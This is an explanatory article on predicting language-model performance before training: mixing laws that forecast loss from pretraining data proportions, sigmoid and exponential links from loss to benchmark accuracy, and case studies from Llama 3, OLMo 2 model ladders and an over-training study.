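# Two-stage prediction from pretraining mixture to loss to downstream behavior

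## Data mixtures, losses and behaviors, and how two fitted curves are chained

A large language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase in which a training program repeatedly adjusts the model to predict the next piece of text. The text comes from sources such as web pages, computer code, encyclopedias, scientific papers and books. The choice of how much of each to use shapes what the finished model does well, and it is hard to correct afterwards because a full-size training run costs too much to repeat.

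Two-stage prediction estimates how a model will perform before it is trained on a given data mixture. The first fitted curve estimates the model's prediction error, or *loss*, from the proportions of the data sources. The second uses that loss to predict something a user would care about, such as the share of test questions the model gets right. Researchers developed the method for scores of that kind. Whether it can also predict behaviors, such as how often a model refuses a request or tells the truth, is a harder question.

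### Mixtures, tokens and losses

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Researchers sort a training corpus into *domains*, usually by source, and the *data mixture* is the set of proportions in which training draws on them. The training program repeatedly picks a domain at random, using those proportions as probabilities, and takes a passage from it. SlimPajama, a public corpus of 627 billion tokens in seven domains, is a typical example. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) lists its default proportions as 52.2% from the web archive Common Crawl, 26.7% from C4 (a cleaned part of the same archive) and 5.2% from the code site GitHub, with arXiv papers, books, Wikipedia and the question site Stack Exchange making up the rest.

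At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and 1% gives 4.6. The *domain loss* is the average loss over held-out text of one kind, such as code. A code loss of 1.98 means the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.66 means about 19%.

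*Task loss* is the same calculation applied to the correct answers in a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia. A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.05 has a loss of 3.0 on that answer, and a better model that gives it 0.2 has a loss of 1.6. If both models still prefer "Sydney", they both get the question wrong, so the improvement shows up in task loss but not in accuracy.

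### Why small runs stand in for large ones

Testing mixtures at full size would mean training a full-size model for each one, so developers train small models on many mixtures and extrapolate. In *REGMIX*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 models of one million parameters each (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model). Together, these took about 2% of the computation of a single one-billion-parameter run.

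Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, used larger proxy models and a more elaborate procedure. For each of 20 mixtures, they trained models of 70 to 410 million parameters on 30 billion tokens. They then fitted one curve to extrapolate to longer training and another to extrapolate to larger models, which gave each mixture an estimated loss for a one-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. They used these estimates to fit the effect of the mixture on loss and search for the best mixture. A one-billion-parameter model trained on that mixture matched one trained on the corpus's default mixture after 73% of the training steps.

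In the main language experiment of Shukor and colleagues, the small runs together used about four times as much computation as the single seven-billion-parameter test run. A fit on that scale saves computation only if the final model is much bigger or the developer reuses the fit for several models.

These predictions depend on what carries over from small models to large ones, and researchers disagree about that. Liu and colleagues assume that mixtures keep their ranking at every scale. They have strong evidence, since regressions fitted on the one-million-parameter models ranked 64 unseen mixtures at one billion parameters with a rank correlation of 97% (100% would be a perfect ordering). Ye and colleagues hold that rankings shift with model size and training length, so they extrapolate every mixture before comparing any. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) gives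 their view some support. Dai and Zheng fitted a law at 200 million parameters and used it to compute the best mixture for that size and the best for 700 million parameters. At 700 million parameters, the mixture computed for that size did better. The two findings are compatible because a ranking of 64 widely scattered mixtures can stay nearly intact while the exact best mixture changes. Assuming a fixed ranking is probably good enough for discarding bad mixtures but less safe for refining a good one.

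### The first stage: from mixture to loss

A *mixing law* is a formula that predicts the loss on one domain from the mixture. A fitting routine searches for the coefficients that best reproduce the losses of the small runs. Below, r_1, r_2 and so on are the shares of the training domains, and L_i is the loss on domain i.

The exponential law came out of a small experiment. Ye and colleagues mixed GitHub code with web text and trained models at five code shares between 25% and 75%. After they subtracted a constant from the loss, its logarithm fell in a straight line as the share rose, which makes the curve an exponential: L = c + s · exp(t · r), with t negative. For more domains they put a weighted sum of all the shares in the exponent:

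L_i = c_i + s_i · exp(Σ_j t_ij r_j)

Here c_i is the loss that no change of mixture removes, s_i scales the rest, and t_ij measures how text from domain j affects the loss on domain i, with a negative value meaning that it helps. The law assumes that all the domains act through this one weighted sum. In a fit to five groups of text from the Pile, an older public corpus, most of the cross-effects were close to zero, but dialogue lowered the loss on internet text, and symbolic material (code and mathematics problems) raised the loss on prose.

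Ye and colleagues rejected a power law in the share, the usual form in this field, because its predicted loss goes to infinity as the share approaches zero. Real losses stay finite. For example, a model trained on no code still predicts code tolerably well from what it learned from other data.

Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BIMIX*, use a power law all the same:

L_i = (B_i / S^β_i + C_i) / r_i^α_i

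S is the number of training steps, and the other letters are coefficients. (The original formula has one more constant in front, which B_i and C_i can absorb.) The formula assumes that the only share that affects a domain's loss is its own, so the loss on code at a 10% code share is the same whether the other 90% is novels or mathematics. This is a strong assumption, but it keeps the number of coefficients small. The problem at zero doesn't matter within the tested range of shares, 0.07% to 73%, but it means the formula can't predict the loss on a domain that the developer drops entirely.

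The additive law of Shukor and colleagues brings in model size N and the number of training tokens D:

L_i = E_i + 1/(Σ_j C_ij r_j^γ_ij) + a/N^α + b/D^β

Because its terms are added together, the law assumes that the mixture raises or lowers the whole loss curve by a fixed amount and has no effect on how much the model gains from more parameters or more data. Under this assumption, the best mixture is the same at every scale. A *joint* law from the same paper also lets a and b depend on the mixture, so the best mixture can change as the model grows, but it needs almost twice as many coefficients per domain.

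RegMix, the method of Liu and colleagues, assumes the least of the four about how loss depends on the mixture. Its simple version is linear regression, L = w_0 + Σ_j w_j r_j, which assumes that each extra percentage point of a domain's share changes the loss by the same amount, whatever the starting mixture. The preferred version uses LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees and assumes no particular shape. Both versions rely on the stable ranking described above because the regression has no term for scale.

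*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) proposes another mixture law and tests it on models of up to 55 billion parameters. Dai and Zheng tried instead to explain why the loss on one domain depends on the shares of the others. In their account, all domains share a core of basic skills but differ in their rare ones. A model of limited capacity cannot learn all the rare skills, so raising one domain's share makes the model learn more of that domain's rare skills and fewer of another's. A second term in their law covers the noise that remains when a model has seen only a few examples of a skill. The law needs five coefficients per domain.

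### How well the laws fit

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the exponential shape most directly, in *Aioli*. They trained 160-million-parameter models on six selections of two, three or all seven SlimPajama domains and fitted the law to the losses. The mean squared error averaged 8.9e-4, or a typical error of about 0.03 in loss. R-squared, the fraction of the variation that a curve accounts for, averaged 0.991.

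That is a close fit, but to the same runs that supplied the coefficients, so it shows that the law has the right shape but doesn't test its forecasts. In the same paper, Chen and colleagues fitted the law to all seven domains almost perfectly (R-squared 0.997) using 40 mixtures. When they used only ten runs to fit the law and choose a mixture, the resulting model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 1.6 points worse than that of a model trained on equal shares of all seven domains, on a base of 26.4. They suspect that ten runs were too few for seven domains, which seems right because each domain's curve alone has nine coefficients.

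They also found that the exponential law has the wrong shape for one pair of domains, books and C4. As the share of books increased, the loss on books fell up to a point and then rose. The law can't change direction in this way, and R-squared dropped to 0.558. This barely affected the choice of mixture, because the odd behavior occurs at lopsided mixtures that nobody would choose. In one run, the law's predicted optimum was 17.6% books, while an exhaustive search found 20%.

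Dai and Zheng give the fullest comparison of the laws' forecasts for unseen mixtures. They took 64 one-billion-parameter models that Liu and colleagues had trained on random mixtures of 17 Pile domains, fitted each law to some of the models and predicted the losses of the others. Relative error is the gap between the predicted and actual loss, divided by the actual loss.

| Mixing law | Mean relative error | Mean absolute error in loss |
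|---|---|---|
| Dai and Zheng, with noise term | 1.5% | 0.034 |
| Dai and Zheng, without it | 2.1% | 0.051 |
| Additive | 2.2% | 0.052 |
| BiMix | 3.0% | 0.144 |
| RegMix (LightGBM) | 6.5% | 0.136 |
| Exponential | 7.0% | 0.059 |

The laws rank differently in the two columns. The exponential law has the largest relative error, but by absolute error it is only slightly worse than the additive law, and BiMix is the worst. This would happen if the exponential law's errors were mostly on domains with low loss, where a small absolute error is a large relative one. For a developer, the error on the domain that matters for the job is more useful than either average.

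Research groups also tend to find their own law the best. Shukor and colleagues ran a similar comparison on four domains, fitting the laws on 25 mixtures and testing them on 59 others. Their additive law had errors of 0.12% to 0.19%, compared with 0.21% to 0.44% for the exponential law and 0.89% to 1.35% for linear regression. The additive law's lead is more believable because it also beat the other three older laws on relative error in the test by Dai and Zheng, who had no stake in it. However, with 17 domains the additive law has 595 coefficients, compared with 34 for BiMix and 85 for the best law in the table.

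The errors in one comparison are ten times those in the other, likely because the two differ in the number of domains and the spread of the mixtures. Shukor and colleagues describe a grid that kept every domain above a minimum share, whereas Liu and colleagues deliberately sampled extremes from 0% to 100%. Ye and colleagues point out that shares lie between 0 and 1, so predicting a new mixture is mostly interpolation, which many formulas can do. Near the edges of that range, there are fewer known mixtures to interpolate from.

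Moving to larger models also adds error. Shukor and colleagues fitted their laws on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and tested them at three billion. The additive law's error was 0.31% on C4 and 4.45% on Wikipedia. Neither law was more accurate on every domain, since the joint law cut the Wikipedia error to 2.09% but raised the GitHub error from 1.17% to 2.51%.

### The second stage: from loss to score

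These laws predict only loss, and both Shukor and colleagues and Dai and Zheng leave the prediction of task performance to future work. A loss can still guide the choice of mixture if it is measured on data that resembles the goal. Shukor and colleagues chose one mixture to minimize the average loss over the seven SlimPajama domains and another to minimize the loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset that developers use in later training. Seven-billion-parameter models trained on these mixtures scored 32% and 37%, respectively, on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question. The default mixture gave 25%, the same as guessing. The two optimized models tied on the commonsense tests HellaSwag and PIQA. The choice of loss therefore mattered, but a developer could not have predicted from the losses alone that the two models would differ by five points on MMLU and not at all on the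 commonsense tests.

That translation is the job of the *link*, a second curve that turns a loss into a score. Its most common form is the *sigmoid link*, an S-shaped curve:

Acc = floor + A/(1 + exp(k(L - L0)))

L is the loss from the first stage, either a domain loss or a task loss. The *floor* is the score of a model that guesses at random, which is 0.25 on a test with four options. A is the distance from the floor to the ceiling. The ceiling, floor + A, may be less than 1 if the test's answer key contains errors. L0 is the loss at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling, and k sets how steep the curve is there. At L0, the score rises at a rate of A · k/4 per unit decrease in loss. The score approaches the floor when the loss is far above L0, because the large exponential makes the fraction close to zero, and it approaches the ceiling when the loss is far below L0.

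To fit the link, a developer needs models whose loss and score are both known. These can be different from the models used to fit the mixing law. *Two-stage prediction* means fitting the two curves separately and using the loss predicted by the first as the input to the second.

The alternative is *direct prediction*, which fits the final score to the mixture or to the amount of computation without predicting the loss first. It is simpler, and it avoids the risk that the loss leaves out something the score depends on. However, small models often score close to the floor, where differences between mixtures are hard to detect. For example, if the link has a floor of 0.25, A = 0.75, k = 6 and L0 = 1.8, two small models with losses of 2.8 and 2.6 would score 25.2% and 25.6%. On a test of a thousand questions, chance alone moves the score by more than a percentage point, so these scores provide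 almost no evidence about which mixture is better, even though the losses clearly differ.

### A worked example

The same invented link can complete a chain. Suppose that small runs have given this mixing law for code loss, where r is the share of code in the mixture:

L = 1.0 + 1.2 exp(-2r)

and that accuracy on a four-option coding test follows

Acc = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + exp(6(L - 1.8)))

At a code share of 0.1, the exponential term is exp(-0.2) = 0.819, and the loss is 1.0 + 1.2 × 0.819 = 1.98, which is 0.18 above the midpoint of the link. Without intermediate rounding, multiplying this difference by 6 gives 1.09, and taking the exponential gives 2.99. The accuracy is therefore 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + 2.99), or 43.8%. At a share of 0.3, the loss is 1.66, which is below the midpoint, and the accuracy is 77.5%.

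| Code share | Predicted code loss | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 31.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 43.8% |
| 0.2 | 1.80 | 62.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.66 | 77.5% |
| 0.4 | 1.54 | 87.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 92.2% |

Each further tenth of code lowers the loss by less than the one before (0.22, then 0.18, then 0.15). Accuracy instead rises most, by 18 points, between shares of 0.1 and 0.2, where the loss crosses the steep part of the link. It rises by only 5 points from 0.4 to 0.5. A developer who looked only at the loss would think the first tenth of code was the most valuable. An error in the predicted loss also causes a larger error in the predicted accuracy on the steep part of the link.

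The example leaves out that more code in the mixture means less of everything else. A real decision therefore needs a mixing law and a link for every ability the developer cares about, with the same mixture as the input to every law.

### Abilities, propensities and the two kinds of model

Accuracy on a coding test measures an *ability*, which is what a model can do when it is trying to give the right answer. A *propensity* is how often a model does something it could either do or not do. For example, a model that can explain how to pick a lock may refuse in 5% of conversations or in 95%. A model may also assign a high probability to the true answer in a quiz but still agree with a user who asserts a false one. Rates of refusal and honesty are propensities. Random guessing doesn't set a minimum for these rates, and a higher rate is not always better. Refusing 90% of requests is good when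 they are for help with poisonings but bad when they are for recipes.

Mixing laws for pretraining forecast the loss of the *base model*, which is the model that pretraining produces. A base model continues text, so if its input is a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions as if the text were an exam paper. *Post-training*, a later and much shorter phase of training on instructions and people's preferences, turns the base model into an assistant that answers, declines and apologizes fairly consistently. Most of the refusals that users see come from the assistant rather than the base model.

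Chen and colleagues also tried the exponential law on post-training mixtures, using nine kinds of instruction task and a pretrained 160-million-parameter model. The fit was looser than in pretraining, with an average R-squared of 0.888, and it again described loss rather than a rate of behavior. In their survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue that the pretraining mixture also affects post-training. They suggest that a corpus heavy in narrow or biased sources may make later safety training harder, while one with plenty of conversation may make it easier. This is plausible, but they don't measure the effect, and neither the mixing laws nor the sigmoid link has a term for it.

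## Llama 3's forecast of ARC Challenge accuracy

Meta published the best-known early example of two-stage prediction in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Before training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, Meta wanted to predict its benchmark scores. Existing scaling laws mostly predicted loss, so Meta added a second step that predicted accuracy from task loss. Developers still use this method, although Llama 3 is long out of date.

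In the first stage, Meta predicted loss from the amount of computation, with the data mixture held fixed, whereas a mixing law predicts loss from the mixture. The second stage, which predicts accuracy from loss, works in the same way.

### From small runs to a forecast

Researchers measure training computation in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Training Llama 3's flagship model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs. Meta's small runs used between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOPs to train models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters.

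With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. For each budget, Meta trained models of several sizes, fitted a parabola to their losses, and took the lowest point as the *compute-optimal* model. Extrapolating from these optima to the full budget suggested training a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta chose.

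Meta also used the compute-optimal models to forecast benchmark accuracy, and demonstrated the method on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice grade-school science questions. It computed the task loss, adjusted for answer length, and fitted a straight line relating that loss to training computation. (The computation must be on a logarithmic scale, because a falling straight line in raw FLOPs would reach impossible negative losses well before 10^25.) Meta extended the line to predict the flagship's task loss. It then fitted a sigmoid relating task loss to accuracy, using both the small models and its older Llama 2 models, and read off the accuracy at the predicted loss.

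Meta found that the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the flagship's final performance, but showed it on a graph and gave no figure in the text. The finished base model scored 96.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±1.1 points. Meta described the extrapolation as covering four orders of magnitude, and the flagship used 3,800 times as much computation as the largest of the small runs.

That is a long way to extrapolate, but 96% is close to the link's ceiling, so even a fairly large error in the predicted loss would have changed the predicted accuracy very little. ARC Challenge is also the only benchmark for which Meta showed a forecast, so it's hard to know how typical the result was.

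### The borrowed Llama 2 models

Meta needed the Llama 2 models because its small runs covered too little of the curve. The Llama 3 flagship used almost 50 times as much computation as the largest Llama 2 model, so the latter used roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOPs, or 80 times as much as the largest small run. The Llama 2 models could therefore provide accuracy measurements at lower losses.

A more recent project shows that a forecast made without such models can be far too low. Delphi is a series of open models that the Marin team trained with one recipe at budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the largest model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. When they fitted the link only to the smaller Delphi models, which scored close to zero, the forecast was also close to zero, 16 to 24 percentage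 points below the true score.

Marin had avoided this problem in the same way as Meta. Marin's *About Delphi* explains that the team fitted its link to outside models, including Qwen 3, Llama 2 and 3, and OLMo 2. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that eleven outside models produced a good link. The chain still forecast poorly when the small runs were far from the target, because the largest Delphi model was near the steep part of the curve, where errors in loss affect the forecast most. They also note that a developer training a model beyond every public one has no stronger models to use for fitting the link.

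Fitting one sigmoid to both Llama 2 and Llama 3 models assumes that a given task loss corresponds to the same accuracy in both families. This assumption is important because the families used different data mixtures and different *tokenizers*, the programs that split text into tokens.

The difference in tokenizers is easier to deal with, because dividing the loss by the answer's length in characters removes it. On a sample of English, Llama 2's tokenizer averaged 3.17 characters per token and Llama 3's averaged 3.94, so an answer of 100 characters would take about 32 and 25 tokens respectively. If a model with each tokenizer gave the whole answer the same probability, with a total loss of 60, their losses per token would be 1.90 and 2.36, but their losses per character would both be 0.60.

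Measuring loss on the correct answers doesn't remove the effect of the training data, because two models with the same loss per character could still get different numbers of questions right if they learned from different text. Meta didn't report separate curves relating loss to accuracy for the two model families, which would have helped to check this. The accurate forecast is only weak evidence that the families shared a curve, since a somewhat different curve with the same ceiling would have given nearly the same forecast. Testing whether the curve changes with the training data requires direct experiments.

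*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) relies on the same assumption. It gives each architecture or corpus its own curves from compute to task loss, but for each task it uses the same link from loss to performance for all the architectures or corpora being compared. The method combines forecasts for 17 tasks into an overall benchmark score. For one held-out model, it predicted 0.3837, close to the actual score of 0.3865. This result comes from a comparison of architectures, so it doesn't show that different corpora can share a link.

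### How Meta chose the data mixture

Meta classified its web pages by the kind of information they contained and cut back categories that are overrepresented online, such as arts and entertainment. It then compared candidate mixtures by training several small models on each one and using them to predict how a large model would perform on the same mixture. After picking a candidate, it trained a larger model on that mixture and checked that model's scores on several benchmarks. The final mixture was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text.

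Meta probably used accuracy forecasts to help choose its pretraining mixture. It refers to the two-stage method when describing its mixture experiments, and when describing that method, it says it used a "similar method" to select the mixture. But Meta didn't say whether it compared predicted losses or predicted accuracies, how many mixtures it tried or how much they differed. The published ARC Challenge forecast used small models trained on the mixture Meta had already chosen, so it can't show whether the two-stage method would have ranked other mixtures correctly.

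Meta also didn't describe a mixing law. Without one, each candidate mixture needs its own set of small runs, and the results are of little use for predicting how untested proportions would perform. Meta considered these runs too inefficient for judging every small, specialized dataset. For those, it took an eight-billion-parameter model halfway through training and trained it on another 40 billion tokens, 30% from the new dataset and 70% from the default mixture, while reducing the learning rate to zero.

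Results from a small model can greatly overstate how much a dataset will help a larger one. In a related experiment, Meta added the training questions of two math benchmarks, GSM8K and the harder MATH, to the last phase of training. The eight-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but the flagship model's gains were negligible.

The flagship's mixture also changed during training. Meta added more non-English text, mathematics and recent web pages, and reduced the share of data that turned out to be lower quality. In the final phase it gave extra weight to very high-quality sources. Meta made several of these changes to improve particular scores, so they may be one reason the forecast was slightly low, although Meta didn't test this.

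### An open test with separate errors

Meta's single graph doesn't show how much error came from each stage. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives that breakdown for eight benchmarks. It forecasts the scores of two models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens.

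The "ladder" consisted of 16 small models, one for each combination of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and four training lengths, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. Training them took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOPs in total, just under 1% of the computation for the two target models.

Bhagia and colleagues changed Meta's first stage to predict task loss from model size N and training tokens D separately:

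L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Total computation alone can't distinguish a small model trained for a long time from a larger one trained briefly. This matters for OLMo 2 because its 7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 28 times as much text as the usual compute-optimal rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends.

They also fitted the link without using models from another family. They used about 1,400 checkpoints, snapshots saved during the small runs, and added an artificial point with a loss of 0 and an accuracy of 100% to fix the top of the curve. All the models, small and large, were trained on the same data mixture, so the experiment tests the two fits without differences in mixture affecting the result. It doesn't test whether a link holds for a new mixture.

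The table gives the errors for the 7-billion-parameter model. The loss column gives the first stage's error. The link column gives the error in accuracy when the link is given the model's actual loss, and the chain column gives the error when it is given the predicted loss. The last two columns give the chain's error in percentage points for each target.

| Task | Loss, relative error | Link, relative error | Chain, relative error | Chain, points (7B) | Chain, points (13B) |
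|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% | 10.4 | 11.1 |

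On the first four tasks, the forecasts were within about 2 points for both models. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. Across all eight tasks, the average relative error for the smaller target was 5.2% in the loss, 3.7% in the link and about 6% in the chain. For the larger target, it was 6.6% in the loss, 3.5% in the link and about 6% in the chain.

The results behind these averages vary widely. On Social IQa, the first stage predicted too high a loss, but the link overestimated accuracy at a given loss, so the errors partly canceled. On CommonsenseQA, predicted accuracy changed so little with loss that an 11.7% error in loss caused only a 4.2% error in accuracy.

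ARC Challenge had the worst forecast of the eight, even though Meta had forecast it so well. The published errors imply that the smaller target scored about 61.5%. Given its actual loss, the link would have predicted about 57%. The first stage also overestimated the loss by about 0.05 bits per byte (the loss divided by the answer's length in bytes). The fitted link has a slope of 0.78 × 5.91/4, or about 1.15, near its midpoint, so this error lowered the forecast by nearly six more points, to about 51%.

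The position on the curve probably explains much of the difference from Meta's result. On the ARC Challenge link that Bhagia and colleagues fitted, the slope at 96% accuracy is about a fifth of the slope at the midpoint. The same error in loss would produce an accuracy error of about one percentage point there, although Meta's link may not have had exactly this shape.

The link's error also tends to be larger on tasks where the loss is noisy. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss varied over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model. Across ten tasks, including two they had left out of the main test for being noisy, this variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the link's error on the smaller target. A developer can check this variation before starting the large run.

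The choice of loss also made a large difference. When they used loss on C4 web text instead of task loss, the ARC Challenge error fell to 0.9 points on the smaller target and 2.5 on the larger one. The average error over eight tasks fell from 3.8 to 2.0 points on the smaller target and from 4.2 to 3.5 on the larger one. They still recommend task loss as the default because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions, and because web loss may not suit tasks in other fields. The second reason is particularly important for choosing a mixture, since adding code at the expense of web text could make web loss worse while improving performance on coding tasks.

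Skipping the loss worked badly in this setup. A single formula that predicted accuracy from model size and training tokens had an average error of more than 30 points, although it did worse than the chain on only four of the eight tasks. It couldn't use the intermediate checkpoints, which was one disadvantage. Other forms of direct prediction may do better. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), a paper from Apple, compares direct prediction with prediction through the loss.

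Making the ladder smaller or the target larger also increased the error. When the ladder used only 0.1% of the smaller target's computation, the MMLU error rose from 1.3% to about 12%. The full ladder still predicted a 32-billion-parameter model's scores on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa within 3 points, but the errors were higher overall.

All these results use *ranked classification*, in which the model's answer is the option with the lowest loss. In the more familiar exam format, where the model sees all the options and picks a letter, small models usually guess at random. So to forecast MMLU scores in that format, Bhagia and colleagues had to use checkpoints from the target runs themselves, up to about halfway through training for the smaller model and a quarter of the way for the larger one. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* notes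 that it isn't obvious which loss to use for tasks without fixed options, such as writing code that must pass tests.

### Probability on the wrong answers

Even with fixed options, accuracy depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong answers, which the loss on the correct answer doesn't measure. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4, for a task loss of 0.92. It gets the question right if each wrong option has a probability of 0.2, but wrong if one of them has 0.6.

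Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) used this example in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* to explain why accuracy is harder to predict than loss. They studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and traced the calculation from loss to accuracy. It starts with the log probability of the correct answer among all possible continuations, then divides the correct answer's probability by the total for the available options, and finally checks whether the correct option has the highest probability.

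On ARC Challenge, the correlation between training compute and the log probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Only about 40% of the questions passed that threshold when the score also took the other answer options into account. The correlation weakened again when the probabilities were converted into right or wrong answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these differences don't cancel out when a benchmark score averages over many questions, because accuracy depends on whether any one wrong option overtakes the correct one. Concentrating probability on a likely wrong option can change the model's answer, even though moving it between two unlikely options does not. They also found that the probabilities of the correct and wrong options tend to rise together as computation increases, but for a given probability on the correct option, the probability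 on the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude.

The sigmoid link is therefore only an average relationship, which works as long as the probabilities of the wrong options change regularly with the task loss. It can be a good approximation within one model family. Bhagia and colleagues found that their ladder models fell on a shared curve for each task, and the link's average error on the target models was under 4%. A new data mixture could disturb that relationship. For example, extra science text might make both the correct answer and a common misconception more probable, which would lower the task loss without improving accuracy.

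Bhagia and colleagues tried one possible fix, a loss that includes the wrong options. The link's average error across the two targets fell from 3.6% to 2.75%, but the full chain's forecasts got worse. Their average error rose from 3.8 to 5.1 points on the smaller target, and from 0.6 to 9.0 points on MMLU.

The new loss varied over a very narrow range. On PIQA, which has two options per question, a loss of 0.69 corresponded to random guessing and 0.65 to an accuracy of 83%, so a tiny error in the predicted loss was enough to spoil the accuracy forecast. The new loss contained more of the information that determines accuracy, but the first stage couldn't predict it precisely enough to improve the accuracy forecast.

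*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network to predict future accuracy from the losses on individual tokens and the accuracy scores so far, which keeps more information than a single loss would. The network outperformed sigmoid links by an average of 44% across 66 tasks. However, it needs early results from the run it is forecasting, so it can't replace a forecast made before training begins.

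## The over-training study of Gadre and colleagues

The OLMo 2 models that Bhagia and colleagues forecast were trained on far more text per parameter than the compute-optimal rule recommends. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, had already tested whether small runs can be used to forecast the performance of such models. They also predicted a loss first and then task performance from it, but they used the loss on ordinary web text instead of benchmark answers. Their forecasts were very accurate for the average over 17 tasks but poor for many individual tasks.

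### Why developers over-train

*Over-training* means training a model on more tokens than would give the lowest loss for the same computation. The computation that trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens, the usual 20 per parameter, could instead train a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 700 billion. The smaller model has a somewhat higher loss but costs about a fifth as much to run. If enough people use it, the savings outweigh the drop in quality. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds that over-training also pays off when a system generates many answers to each question, since a smaller model can make more attempts for the same money.

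Developers now over-train much more heavily than they did in 2024. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) reports token counts for 257 base models. Among *dense* models, which use all their parameters on every token, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models with fewer than one billion parameters, 1,040 for those with one to ten billion, and 210 for those with ten to a hundred billion. Gadre and colleagues tested ratios only up to 640, and more than half of the dense models below ten billion parameters were trained above that.

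### The models and the loss formula

The testbed has 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three corpora. C4 (138 billion tokens) and RefinedWeb (600 billion) are filtered web text, while RedPajama (1.15 trillion) also includes code, books and papers. On each corpus, Gadre and colleagues trained models of four small sizes at ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter, or as high as the corpus size allowed. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model at two ratios and a 6.9-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter.

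They took each corpus as it was and fitted separate curves to it, so their formulas have no term for the data mixture. The first formula predicts loss from computation and the degree of over-training:

L = E + (a · M^η + b · M^−η) · C^−η

L is the loss on held-out C4 text, whichever corpus the model trained on. C is the training computation in FLOPs, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. M is the number of tokens per parameter. E is the loss that no amount of computation removes, η sets how quickly the rest shrinks as computation grows, and a and b are scaling constants.

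This is the formula that Bhagia and colleagues used, with its two exponents set equal and its inputs rewritten. The term with a grows with M and represents the loss due to having too few parameters, while the term with b shrinks with M and represents the loss due to having too little text. Since M appears only inside the brackets, a given amount of over-training multiplies the removable part of the loss by the same factor at every budget. With the constants for RedPajama, raising M from 20 to 640 tokens per parameter at equal computation makes that part about 18% larger.

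Gadre and colleagues fitted the four constants to only five models. They trained the four small sizes at 20 tokens per parameter and the smallest one again at 320. Training the five models took about 100 hours on a single A100 chip, not counting an earlier search through 435 small models for good settings.

The formula is less reliable at low ratios of tokens to parameters. It predicts that the best ratio is between 3.4 and 7.4, depending on the corpus, but actual runs at 5 deviated from the trend, and runs anywhere from 10 to 80 came close to the best loss. Gadre and colleagues suspect this happened because they tuned their settings at a ratio of 20 and fitted the curve only to runs at 20 or above.

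### From loss to error rate

The second formula is the link:

Err = ε − k · exp(−γL)

Err is the average *top-1 error*, the share of test items on which the model's first choice is wrong. ε is the error that the curve approaches when the loss is very high. k scales how far the error falls below ε, and γ sets how sharply the error changes with loss.

Unlike a sigmoid, this curve has no midpoint and does not level off at the top. Accuracy rises faster and faster as the loss falls. The two curves are nearly the same for weak models, because at losses far above its midpoint a sigmoid is almost exactly an exponential. The exponential link therefore suits models that still get many items wrong, and it has one fewer constant to fit. It would poorly suit a nearly solved benchmark such as ARC Challenge, where Llama 3 reaches 96% and accuracy has to flatten out.

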